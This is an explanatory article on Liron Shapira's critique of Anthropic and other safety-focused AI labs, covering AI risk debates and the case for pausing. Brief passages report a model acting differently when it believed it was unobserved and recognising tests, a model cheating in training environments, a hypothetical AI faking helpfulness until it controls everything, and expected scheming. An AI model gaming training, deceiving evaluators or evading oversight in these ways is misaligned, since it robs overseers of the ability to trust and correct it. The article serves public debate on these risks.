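# Liron Shapira's criticism of Anthropic and other safety-focused AI labs

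## Shapira's view of AI risk and the companies he criticises

Liron Shapira is a technology entrepreneur who hosts *Doom Debates*, an interview and debate show about whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. He is a persistent critic of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and of other safety-focused labs, which build or aim to build the most advanced AI and give safety as a main reason for their existence. He argues that their careful image makes a reckless race look acceptable. He calls part of this "tractability washing", meaning the presentation of an unsolved safety problem as one that a company's safety team will probably solve in time. The force of his complaint depends on how dangerous the technology is.

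Theo Jaffee introduced Shapira on a podcast as an angel investor, the chief executive of the counselling start-up Relationship Hero, and one of Twitter's most prominent advocates for AI safety. Shapira's interest in the subject predates the current AI boom. At 20 he came across the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for some two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a June 2026 conversation with the podcaster Peter Clarke, Shapira, then 38, said he still agreed with Yudkowsky on just about everything that matters. Guests on his own show have included Yudkowsky, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and, he says, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. He supports PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. He is enthusiastic about technology in general and mostly accepts the label "techno-optimist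 libertarian". He uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, on an app with thousands of daily users.

People in this debate ask one another for their P(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Shapira gave his as "about fifty, but it's creeping up" in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an episode of Doom Debates from 4 February 2026. In June he told Clarke 50% by 2050, and explained that he meant an even chance of a future with less value in it than the present. In an earlier episode, *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, he had said 50% by 2040, and the move to a later date doesn't quite fit with "creeping up". He treats the figure as rough, though. He allows himself tens of percentage points either way, regards 12% as a sane answer, and says he chose 50% largely to distinguish his view from that of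 people who say 0.01%.

### Three claims at LessOnline

On 6 June 2026, Shapira defended his position at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, against a queue of challengers whom the audience could vote off the stage. He had divided his position into three claims. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, is coming soon. The second is that nobody will align the first such systems, that is, make them reliably pursue what their makers or users intend. The third is that even if somebody did, the resulting balance of power would kill us.

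Shapira found the claim about timing the easiest to defend, partly because he defined "soon" broadly. He meant within ten years, but would still count 2050. One challenger thought that training such a system might take more electricity than the Earth can supply. Shapira replied that a human brain runs on 20 watts. The challenger then claimed only "not before 2032", which Shapira readily conceded. Another challenger accepted that superhuman coding agents were coming but doubted that they would lead straight to a godlike intelligence. Shapira claimed no special insight on this question. He defers to the forecasters and thinks a difference of a few years is hardly worth arguing about.

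He had a harder time defending his claim about the balance of power, which assumes that alignment works in the narrow sense that every AI does what its owner wants, and that many owners have one. Shapira expects an arms race much less stable than the nuclear one, with more parties, arsenals that nobody can count, and a constant temptation to strike before a rival finishes its defences. Several challengers rejected the premise that there would be many owners. They said that the leading labs are a month or two apart, and that an aligned superintelligence with a month's head start could prevent any rival from appearing. A participant named Marius told him that he was assuming many owners because it made his case easier. Shapira granted that a single dominant, aligned AI would avoid the problem, and so would several AIs clever enough to negotiate a peace. When asked whether one lab was likely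 to pull away from the rest, he said he had not thought about it and could go either way.

A couple of weeks later he told Clarke that the peaceful version had somewhat convinced him. He said most of his probability of disaster now comes from the first superintelligences not caring what humanity wants. The case therefore depends on alignment, with the balance-of-power claim as a fallback.

### Why he expects alignment to fail

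Developers shape a model's behaviour mainly by reinforcement. They score its outputs, adjust its internal numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and count on the model to generalise the lesson. Shapira calls these black-box methods because they judge the model by its outputs. At LessOnline he compared the resulting model to a student who gets top marks without learning the subject, by spotting giveaways in the questions and seeing the answers reflected in a mirror. A teacher might discover this by setting another test, but developers can't keep testing an AI once it has more power than they do.

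Anthropic accepts much of this. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that no one knows how to train very powerful AI to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its pre-release evaluations as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal state to make it believe it was unobserved, its behaviour got worse, which closely resembles the case of Shapira's student.

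Amodei's response is interpretability, the study of what a network is computing inside. Anthropic can now pick out tens of millions of internal features that correspond to human concepts, and it audits new models for signs of deception before releasing them. Shapira thinks the companies have studied the insides of their models far too little to rely on what they see, though neither he nor Amodei says how much study would be enough.

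Ishan, a LessOnline participant, made the most awkward objection. He said a network starts out blank, with no inclination to kill anyone, and asked why anyone should assume that training paints a friendly surface over a hostile core. If Claude lies about the quality of its code, he argued, its developers have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Shapira replied that before there was life on Earth, self-replicating chemistry was a state the planet would eventually enter and never leave, and that superintelligent software that copies itself is another such state. He said it would take only one runaway system, possibly from a company with good intentions, much as some computer viruses have done more damage than their creators meant. Ishan asked for evidence that AI was heading there, and the audience voted him off while Shapira was still replying. Shapira's argument explains why a single escape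 might be irreversible, but gives little reason to think an escape is likely.

### The goal engine, and Amodei's objection

Shapira tries to supply that reason with his "goal engine" argument. He compares an AI to a car. The steering is the AI's personality, such as Claude's good manners and refusals, and the engine is whatever enables the system to work out which actions would achieve a given goal.

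An AI that can do what its makers promise, such as run companies or make scientific discoveries, must be able to compare plans and tell which is most likely to succeed. That ranking depends on facts about the world, not on the AI's character, so a kind AI and a vicious one, if both are competent, will agree on the most effective way to steal a billion dollars. A developer cannot simply train this knowledge away, because an AI that has to anticipate an opponent must work out what someone without its scruples would do. Customers also mostly want the version of an AI that gets the job done.

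If all this is right, a small change could point the same engine at a different goal. Somebody might switch off the refusals, or ask a friendly, superintelligent Claude for a short program that grows into an equally clever AI, which might not share Claude's personality. Claude's friendliness would then be weak evidence about how its successors will behave. Shapira adds the older idea of instrumental convergence, which holds that money, power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so effective plans tend to include them no matter who is planning.

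Amodei's essay disputes that older idea. He argues that pessimists who think training will inevitably produce power-seeking AI mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. He writes that people who do not build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat explanations of them turn out to be wrong. The pessimists' argument assumes a model "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", but Anthropic's researchers find that models are much messier. Models learn a vast range of humanlike personas from their initial training text. Later training seems mostly to select among these, and can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so that it need not derive its methods from the goal alone.

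In one of Amodei's examples, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic fixed this by inviting Claude to cheat, on the grounds that this would help expose flaws in the environments. A single-minded maximiser would be unlikely to behave this way, but Amodei does not find the example reassuring. He accepts a looser pessimism, in which unpredictable systems develop odd behaviours and some of these prove persistent and destructive. He rejects the idea that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable.

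In the February episode, Shapira replied that Amodei had answered a different argument. His own claim is about what a working system will be able to do, regardless of how it was trained. He also argued that the number of goals doesn't matter, because a chess player's goal of checkmate covers many positions, and an AI that wants several things at once just has a goal that takes longer to describe. His guest Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added that Amodei's own forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" presupposes machines that choose actions for their results. Jeremy Gillen has changed his mind for much the same reason. He used to think a lightly tuned language model would probably stay safe, but now thinks useful superhuman ability requires some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes.

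Shapira has the better argument on the narrow point. Mixed motives do not stop a system from planning well, and it is odd to demand definitive proof of a risk that Amodei himself takes seriously. But the goal engine argument also requires that planning ability be easy to separate from personality, and for this Shapira mostly offers analogies, along with Stewart's remark that users already jailbreak models out of their personas. In a neural network, the same weights hold the skills and the dispositions. Whether the two get easier or harder to separate as models grow is an empirical question that neither man settles. If they do separate, the most direct consequence is that a person could redirect the engine, which is a serious danger of misuse. It takes a further argument to show that Claude would turn on anyone unprompted. Stewart also raised a doubt about successors, suggesting that a capable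 enough AI could probably solve the alignment problem for whatever it builds, though this leaves open what that AI's values really are.

Amodei's evidence all comes from models weaker than the ones in dispute. He concedes that hidden traps in training are particularly likely to show up as systems become more powerful than humans. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists, which is almost exactly what Shapira predicts. He told Clarke that today's AIs are a net good 99.99% of the time, but that something will "snap" when they become better than people at steering events from end to end. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose *Doom Debates* episode Shapira recommends, takes a similar view in *Foom & Doom 2*. He thinks the niceness of current language models is probably not a front for scheming, but that we should expect future AI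 to scheme by default unless somebody finds new technical ideas. The problem with predicting such a break is that no amount of good behaviour beforehand can count against it. Claude's record is weak evidence on both Amodei's and Shapira's accounts, though Shapira sometimes talks as if it were no evidence at all.

### Anthropic and the other companies

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Members of the founding team had worked out the scaling laws, which describe how AI improves predictably with more computation and data, and had led the training of GPT-3. They concluded that AI might soon have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, and were not confident that it would go well. The company builds frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, because it believes serious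 safety research requires them. It has also published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out rules it will follow to manage the risks as its models improve.

Shapira mocks Anthropic as "the king of the silos", a company building the best missile silo and the missile at the same time. He does not think it is the worst lab, and he ranks Amodei above both OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Shapira says Altman has argued that improving AI's capabilities is the best way to work on alignment, an argument Shapira finds "too clever by half" and suspiciously convenient. He also criticises Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, started in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Hetzner (2024) reported that the founders chose the name to reflect the company's purpose.

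### Getting ready to stop

Shapira wants an enforced pause in the development of more capable frontier AI, preferably under an international treaty. In June 2026, an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to suspend two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, recorded on 16 June, Shapira welcomed the result despite calling the government's handling a "clown show", because people could no longer claim that a government was unable to stop an AI model. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

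Shapira compares AI progress to the flight of Icarus. In his view, each model makes life better until capabilities grow out of control and everything collapses, so stopping never feels right. He therefore advises preparing to stop, then stopping before the breakthrough that lets AI take over the research. He would probably stop today. When the host Nathan Labenz pressed him on what exactly to ban, he was vague and said that policy was not really his field, but he suggested pausing upgrades to frontier capabilities for a while. Existing models would keep running while theorists tried to work out what a superintelligence would want to do, and their results might justify starting again.

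The other host, Prakash Narayanan, objected that the industry was spending well over a trillion dollars on the assumption of growth, and that a halt would cause a depression. Shapira thought today's models could earn the money back from uses people have already found. He also admitted that he would have called for a pause three years earlier, that humanity has since "gambled and won", and that he would not give back any of the resulting models. But he cannot say where the point of no return lies, and he thinks every win brings it closer.

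## Why Shapira says safety-focused labs make the race look acceptable

Shapira wants the companies to stop, and he thinks their safety work is one reason so few people ask them to. He explained why in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, a mid-2025 *Doom Debates* interview with Miles, who makes popular YouTube videos about AI safety. Miles had recently encouraged viewers to consider technical safety careers and mentioned the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

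Shapira thinks safety teams make tractability washing possible. A company sets up a safety team to work on alignment while everyone else makes the models more capable. This suggests that a good team can solve alignment in the time available, say five years. If anyone asks whether the team will finish in time, the company answers that it will do its best. Shapira thinks adults who saw a high probability of failing despite their best efforts would discuss what to do about a problem they might not be able to solve. He thinks the companies, intentionally or not, steer people away from that discussion.

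Management decides to go ahead before anyone joins the safety team, which helps to keep that decision from being questioned. The team's job is to do the best research possible, and nobody is employed to tell the company that going ahead would be reckless. Miles pointed out that aircraft makers and civil engineers do employ people to say that a plane will crash or a bridge will collapse. Shapira replied that AI companies have such people too, but only for individual models, and that nobody asks whether building ever more capable models is irresponsible in itself. Miles conceded this, and had little faith in the checks on individual models either. He expected management to overrule the safety staff if they said that a model needed a five-year research project first.

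The weak point in Shapira's account is what outsiders supposedly infer from a safety team. A company can have one without promising to solve the problem, just as a hospital can research an incurable disease without promising a cure. But the hospital isn't spreading the disease, whereas an AI company employs both the safety team and the people creating the hazard. His complaint is really about that combination, and about a company that never says which safety findings would make it stop.

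### OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

Shapira's main example is OpenAI's "superalignment" team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, put Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It closed the team in May 2024, after both men left. In Shapira's account, the people running the programme agreed that they did not yet know how to align a superintelligence, the programme failed, and OpenAI carried on regardless, which he thinks should be warning enough.

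The example fits the end of his account better than the beginning. OpenAI had publicly admitted that the problem was unsolved, though its four-year deadline implied that a team could solve it on a schedule. When the team closed, OpenAI abandoned the schedule but kept developing new models. The team lasted less than a year, so its closure doesn't show that alignment is intractable. Leike complained on leaving that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. That is a serious criticism of OpenAI, and it suggests that the company lost interest before the researchers ran out of ideas.

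Sutskever went on to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Shapira takes the name to imply that Sutskever doesn't believe OpenAI is building safe superintelligence, and thinks Sutskever should say so outright. Shapira is guessing at Sutskever's views from a company name, and the founders' launch statement is better evidence. In it, they described safety and capabilities as technical problems to solve in tandem. They promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but did not say what they would do if safety fell behind.

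Shapira calls Anthropic "arguably the biggest offenders", though he accepts that many people there have their hearts in the right place, understand the problem, and go to bed as stressed as he does. He thinks this makes things worse, because when the people who care most about safety build frontier AI, it seems all right for anybody to build it. He doesn't spell it out, but it follows that Anthropic can't answer the charge by being more careful, because a better reputation would make the race look even more acceptable.

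Shapira names no rival that has used Anthropic as its excuse, and OpenAI was building large models before Anthropic existed. The effect is more plausible for people deciding whether to help Anthropic. Wei Dai, a computer engineer with a long-standing interest in AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in the company, mainly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans. Jaan Tallinn hesitated for the same reason but invested. Tallinn thinks it plausible, though unclear, that having investors known to worry about AI helped the company recruit its first staff.

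### Whether the staff believe it

Tractability washing does not require anyone to lie. Shapira told Miles that most people usually tell outsiders what they tell themselves, and he doubted that whistleblowers would have much to reveal. Once employees accept that they are doing their best on a solvable problem, their private decisions probably look reasonable too. Miles largely agreed but worried that running one of these companies gradually changes how a person thinks, until they lose track of what they had planned to do there.

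Shapira was harsher in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble*, an essay from February 2026. In its subtitle, he accuses AI companies of not understanding why the problem is hard, "so they fake working on it". He also writes that the companies have decided to stop mentioning the real challenge because doing so would expose their efforts as inadequate. This accusation of concealment is hard to reconcile with what he told Miles. Elsewhere in the essay he returns to self-deception, describing safety research as a way for researchers to sleep at night and for policymakers to feel that somebody has ticked the "AI safety plan" box.

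Shapira dismisses both behavioural testing and interpretability as psychoanalysis, based on an analogy with computers. Early engineers had to worry about the quirks of the components, but nobody now predicts what a program will do by studying the electricity in the transistors. He expects mature AI to go the same way, so that we will learn more about it from its success at steering events than from any quirk in its construction. The analogy describes one way the research could become useless, but it depends heavily on the goal engine argument and does not establish that AI will develop like that.

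The record is against Shapira on concealment, at least for Anthropic. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, states the problem in its title. Its author thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned, and thanks Leike and the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, among others, for discussing the draft. People at Anthropic mention the hard problem to one another and in public. They keep building AI anyway, which is closer to what Shapira described to Miles than to a cover-up.

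### The missing mood

Shapira also objects to the way the companies' leaders talk. He often complains of a "missing mood", meaning that a speaker doesn't sound as alarmed as their own beliefs warrant. In his February discussion of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called this his most important reaction to the essay. Amodei thinks superintelligence could arrive within a couple of years. Shapira's guest, Stewart, added that Amodei indirectly acknowledges that developers lack the techniques to control it reliably. Shapira thought that anyone who believed this should sound as if lives were at stake. By the end of the episode he had softened this to "mostly missing", since Amodei does convey that the stakes are high.

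Tone is poor evidence of belief. Miles is known for discussing extinction in an even voice, and Stewart remarked in the same episode that a person can believe something incredibly bleak without feeling bleak all day. Shapira is also inconsistent about what Amodei believes. He had agreed with Miles that many AI company leaders consider the danger about as high as he does, but in February he spoke as if Amodei put it below 2%, while admitting that he was putting words in Amodei's mouth. Amodei's composure needs explaining if his estimate is close to Shapira's. If it is below 2%, his mood fits his beliefs well enough, and the two men disagree about how likely the danger is.

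The same complaint can also be made against Shapira. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a mid-2026 episode, he invited Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, to make the case against him. He volunteered that he gushes about Claude Code and owns AI stocks such as Google, hoping to profit before the crash he expects. Elmore said that investing in AI was playing with fire. She complained of people, apparently including him, who give a high P(doom) but insist on using the tools and never quite act accordingly.

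Shapira has firmer grounds for objecting to how Amodei describes his opponents. Amodei attacks "doomerism", which he associates with the belief that doom is inevitable and with a "quasi-religious" way of thinking. Stewart replied that if he thought doom was inevitable, he would be relaxing. Shapira said that people like him are screaming because they believe an off button still exists. They have a point, since nobody campaigns for a treaty to prevent something they consider inevitable. Amodei accepts a looser pessimism himself, so he isn't arguing only with a straw man, but his label for these critics describes a view they don't hold.

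The word "religious" offended Shapira more. He said that Amodei had deep conversations with Yudkowsky and others at Stewart's institute in 2014, and so knows the strongest version of their argument. Because the essay doesn't name the doomers it criticises, readers can apply the description to all of them. Shapira called Amodei a "doom de-legitimizer", someone who uses the public's trust in his judgement to make talk of extinction less respectable. Stewart found it ironic that Amodei warns that extreme proposals provoke a backlash, then describes the people making them in terms likely to encourage one.

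Stewart also defended the essay. He thought its practical effect would come from its broadest message, that AI keeps getting more powerful and could end very badly. He said the public needs to hear both points, because it is a little risky to convince people that AI is powerful without also convincing them that it is dangerous. He was glad that Amodei had explained his views at all, given how little other industry leaders say.

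Neither man had any evidence about what readers concluded. Shapira's own experience somewhat weakens his charge, because he estimates that three-quarters of the ordinary people he talks to nod along when he suggests that AI might kill everyone. If they are typical, Amodei has not made the idea disreputable among the general public. Policymakers and people in the industry follow Amodei more closely, so the charge is more plausible if Shapira means them.

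### Making the race faster

Shapira tends to treat two charges against Anthropic as one, that it makes the race respectable and that it speeds the race up. They are separate, because a company could make the race respectable while trailing far behind, or speed it up while condemning it. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up the race is also different in kind from the evidence that it has made the race respectable.

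In Anthropic's favour, the company said in its 2023 statement of its safety views that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude to the public once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic may have given up a chance to start the chatbot boom. Although this is the company's own account, holding Claude back had a commercial cost.

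People disagree about whether Anthropic promised to keep holding back. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, reportedly believed that it had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. According to a critic who asked them, some employees have since said that this was never a commitment and was more like a priority at the time. Anthropic now competes at the frontier, but without a written promise it is hard to say whether it broke one.

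In May 2026 Anthropic hired Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had worked at OpenAI and for Elon Musk. In the 22 May livestream *Anthropic's New Hire Should WORRY You, AI is a Math Genius*, Shapira said that Karpathy's task was recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. He read out a post by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which connected the hire with an Anthropic paper on how the United States and its allies could keep their lead over China. Shapira agreed with Soares, who accused the company of encouraging a race without even acknowledging that countries might coordinate, and called this "not good guys behavior".

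The blogger Scott Alexander had asked in the same exchange whether Anthropic was doing about the best it could and deserved some credit for that. Although the hire had raised a question about speed, Shapira replied with his argument about respectability. He repeated a crude analogy from the thread about a teacher who wants credit for taking precautions while doing something no teacher should do. Anthropic might be "the best of the worst", he said, but dwelling on that legitimises the rest.

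The hire is relevant to the speed of AI development. Shapira played a video by Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance that some company will hand AI development over to its own model by the end of 2028. Wiblin said that he would make recursive self-improvement illegal, and that he and Clark both consider it too dangerous. Anthropic is therefore recruiting for work that, by Wiblin's account, one of its founders considers too dangerous.

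All this shows that Anthropic is racing, but it is harder to establish how much slower the race would be without it. Tallinn argues that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he and Moskovitz had refused. He may be right about the money, but we still wouldn't know what Anthropic's researchers would have done if nobody had founded it, or how hard OpenAI would have pushed without a rival. Shapira can argue that Anthropic lends the race respectability without knowing how much it has sped the race up, but he would need to know this to show that Anthropic has brought superintelligence nearer.

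### Asking the labs to say it openly

Miles does not share all of Shapira's pessimism. He told Shapira that he saw plausible arguments on both sides about how hard alignment is. Alignment that doesn't have to extend to true superintelligence looks relatively manageable to him, but he is much less sure about the full problem. He also distinguishes between whether people could solve it and whether our civilisation is on track to do so. The technical work feels doable to him, but getting a "pile of monkeys" to organise themselves to do it feels a lot harder.

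This supports Shapira's complaint better than his own argument does. Nobody has shown that alignment is intractable, and a company that employs people to work on it isn't pretending just because they might fail. The complaint requires only the weaker claim that the companies are not on course to solve alignment before they build the AI that requires it. Miles wanted safety staff who would politely say so at lunch every day.

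The two men also agreed on what Anthropic should say in public. Miles suggested that it tell governments that it has to compete because it thinks it is better equipped than its rivals, but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Shapira compared the company to a man jogging towards a cliff with his hands glued to the bumper of a car, who should be shouting that he hopes somebody will stop the car. Miles found the metaphor awkward but endorsed the message. Such a statement could matter a good deal. Shapira told Elmore that campaigners could more or less get a pause done if the companies supported one. He acknowledged in February that Amodei had already said he would slow down if he could arrange it with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the others.

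Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. Huamani (2026) reported that Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor its competitors were acting responsibly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, and his resignation post had over 115 million views by the next day.

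Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he said that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that Coxon did not call the safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate to the pressure it was under, and he did not think private companies should be making this decision alone.

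Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether current work was leading to one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

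Shapira had said that it was nobody's job to tell the company to stop. Hubinger's statement doesn't quite refute him, because it called the problem unsolved without calling for a halt. But it is hard to describe a company as dispelling doubts about tractability when its head of alignment science announces that it has no plan. Coxon and Marks give a simpler explanation for why the work continues, which is that the staff know how bad things are but expect somebody worse to get there first if they stop. Tractability washing may help explain why outsiders tolerate the race, but it doesn't seem to be why Anthropic's own researchers keep working.

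Hubinger and Marks supplied much of the candour that Miles and Shapira had asked for, and Marks included the part about being stuck to the car. Neither expressed the wish that everyone would stop. The closest statement was a July letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, which more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had signed by Nolan's count. The signatories, like Hubinger and Marks, spoke as individuals, and Anthropic had made no corporate response to Coxon when The Next Web published its article.

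## The case for building frontier models in order to shape them

Anthropic's researchers keep working largely because they expect someone less careful would take their place. Under this counterfactual argument, a careful company should build frontier AI because others would build it anyway, with less care. Holden Karnofsky defended the argument at length to Wiblin in July 2025. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, then joined Anthropic in 2025. He warned that he is not neutral, since he is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.

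He does not defend the race. He rated humanity's handling of AI "pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10. He gives roughly even odds of a good outcome if people carry on recklessly, which makes him about as pessimistic as Shapira. The two men disagree mainly about what a worried person should do.

### What a frontier company can do

Karnofsky thinks a company with leading models can reduce the risk in ways that outsiders can't. It can invent safeguards cheap enough for rivals to copy, such as filters that make it harder to trick a model into helping with forbidden tasks. If being responsible helps it recruit, rivals will have to compete on responsibility too. It can also report publicly how powerful models behave in testing and in use.

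He told Wiblin that the campaign for cage-free eggs is his precedent for low-cost AI safeguards. Advocates funded by Open Philanthropy pressed grocers and fast-food companies to stop selling any other kind. Ten protesters could be enough to win a pledge, and he thinks companies have kept perhaps half of their pledges or more. The campaign worked because the change cost the companies little, and he believes AI companies could adopt many safeguards at similarly low cost.

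Hens benefit from every shop that switches, even if others don't, but partial adoption is worth much less in AI if Shapira is right that a single runaway system could be irreversible. Karnofsky answers that several responsible companies could use their own AIs to detect and counter a rogue one. But he is arguing for improving a bad situation while it lasts, since he sees no way to make the risk low without government policy and thinks real assurance would mean getting out of the race.

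In 2023, Anthropic gave three scientific reasons for building frontier models: the most serious safety problems might arise only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow. The company admitted that research motivated by safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. But it thought too much caution would also be harmful, because it would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier.

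That is a good reason for one company not to halt alone, but a weaker one for everybody not to halt together, because the frontier would then stop moving and careful researchers could catch up with it. Shapira would keep existing models running. He told Miles that development should resume once alignment research had shown that it was very likely to go well, and mentioned Yudkowsky's idea of enhancing human intelligence to get a smarter team for the job. Today's models also offer much more to study than those of 2023. In *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*, an early 2026 conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, Shapira compared Claude Code to a staff of four senior engineers.

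A remark by Karnofsky himself shows why informing the world may be difficult. He told Wiblin that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest until it writes everyone's code and runs everything. Researchers would then probably have no convincing evidence against it, so a frontier company might have little to report when a warning was most needed. Anthropic promised in 2023 to sound the alarm if alignment proved essentially unsolvable, and to act as though it might be unsolvable until there was sufficient evidence otherwise. Shapira thinks it is already time to sound the alarm.

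Karnofsky's most ambitious hope is that AI will do the safety research. He thinks fairly simple measures might get useful work out of AIs of roughly human ability, and that a few months of this could yield "millions of person-years" of research before superintelligence arrives. Shapira pictures alignment and capability as two lines on a graph, and wants the alignment line to reach its goal first. Karnofsky's plan would use capability to raise the alignment line. Shapira accepts that the two sometimes help each other, but says people can make progress on one without the other. The plan also requires a company to spend those months on safety while its rivals use similar AIs to build more powerful ones.

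### Would others build it anyway?

Karnofsky told Wiblin that too many of the players in the AI race don't want to slow down. He therefore thinks the race is poorly explained by the prisoner's dilemma, a common description in which every company would rather go slowly but none dares to slow down first. In his view, that description explains almost nothing about AI. Some players don't believe in the risks, and others may not care. If Anthropic withdrew, he said, they would be delighted to have one fewer competitor and an easier time recruiting. He expects that AI development would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome that slowdown but thinks the world would be worse off overall.

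Amodei also doubts that a general pause could work. In February, Stewart told Shapira that *The Adolescence of Technology* calls one "fundamentally untenable", partly because the formula for powerful AI is so simple. Shapira saw the point, saying that people can't suppress fire for ever because they will keep seeing things burn. But he said "eventually" might mean a hundred years, and he cares about the difference between two years and ten or twenty. Stewart, whose institute has drafted a treaty, added that the formula needs chips that are extremely hard to manufacture, which a treaty could control.

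A long delay would be valuable if researchers used it well, so Shapira has a good answer to Amodei. He has not answered Karnofsky, because nobody thinks that Anthropic's departure alone would cause a ten-year delay. Only an agreement could do that, so the important question is whether Anthropic's presence in the race makes one less likely.

Shapira thinks that Amodei's pessimism about coordination makes it less likely. Amodei has said he would slow down if his rivals did, yet he tells readers that coordination can't be achieved. Stewart called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since people who expect everyone else to defect will defect too. Shapira and Stewart had complained earlier in the episode about critics who say that talk of doom is self-fulfilling. The two views are consistent, because believing in a treaty makes it easier to negotiate, but, as Stewart said, believing that alignment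 is solved doesn't solve it.

Shapira also criticizes how Amodei compares slowing down with building superintelligence. He calls the choice "a rock and a hard place" and argues that because both options are bad, listing the faults of one doesn't justify the other. He thinks slowing down is less bad, and suspects that Amodei knows this.

*roon's Heroic Duty*, a *Doom Debates* interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast in late 2024, contains a more confident version of the labs' case. Roon, a pseudonymous member of OpenAI's technical staff who was speaking for himself, thought it important that "the good guys" build strong AI first, so that their systems could repair security holes before terrorists exploited them. He called this a delicate plan, like balancing on razor wires, but put the chance of total destruction below 1%. That figure excluded other disasters, such as a military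 dictatorship run on AI.

Shapira granted that with a P(doom) of 1% he would keep building AI too. He described a pause as a bad plan for people desperate enough to need one. Roon didn't think a pause was possible, even if campaigners controlled every AI company in the Bay Area.

Nathan Labenz, who introduced the rebroadcast, said he distrusts any analysis that starts by sorting people into good guys and bad guys. Roon's employer is one of the rivals Anthropic's staff consider less careful than themselves. If every company reasons this way, they will all race, and most will be wrong about being the best choice, though one may still be right. Elmore made a related complaint to Shapira. She calls "I had to because of the counterfactual" the "Anthropic defense", and says its users can make up whatever counterfactual suits them.

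### An illustrative calculation

An example with invented numbers, which are not Shapira's, illustrates the disagreement. Suppose catastrophe is 15% likely if a careful lab builds superintelligence first and 30% likely if another lab does. Suppose also that the careful lab has a 30% chance of being first if it enters the race. If it stays out, there is a 20% chance of a coordinated stop, which would remove the risk entirely.

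If the lab stays out, the total risk is 80% of 30%, or 24%. If it enters and nobody stops, the risk is 30% of 15% plus 70% of 30%, or 25.5%. Any chance of a stop reduces that figure in proportion. Entry therefore raises the total risk only if it cuts the chance of a stop from 20% to below about 6%. The second column of the table shows the same calculation for a world where care makes little difference.

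| | Care matters a lot | Care matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the careful lab is first | 15% | 80% |
| Risk if another lab is first | 30% | 85% |
| Total risk if the careful lab stays out | 24% | 68% |
| Risk if it enters and nobody stops | 25.5% | 83.5% |
| Entry does net harm if the chance of a stop falls below | about 6% | about 18.6% |

In the second case, entry does net harm once it lowers the chance of a stop by more than about 1.4 percentage points.

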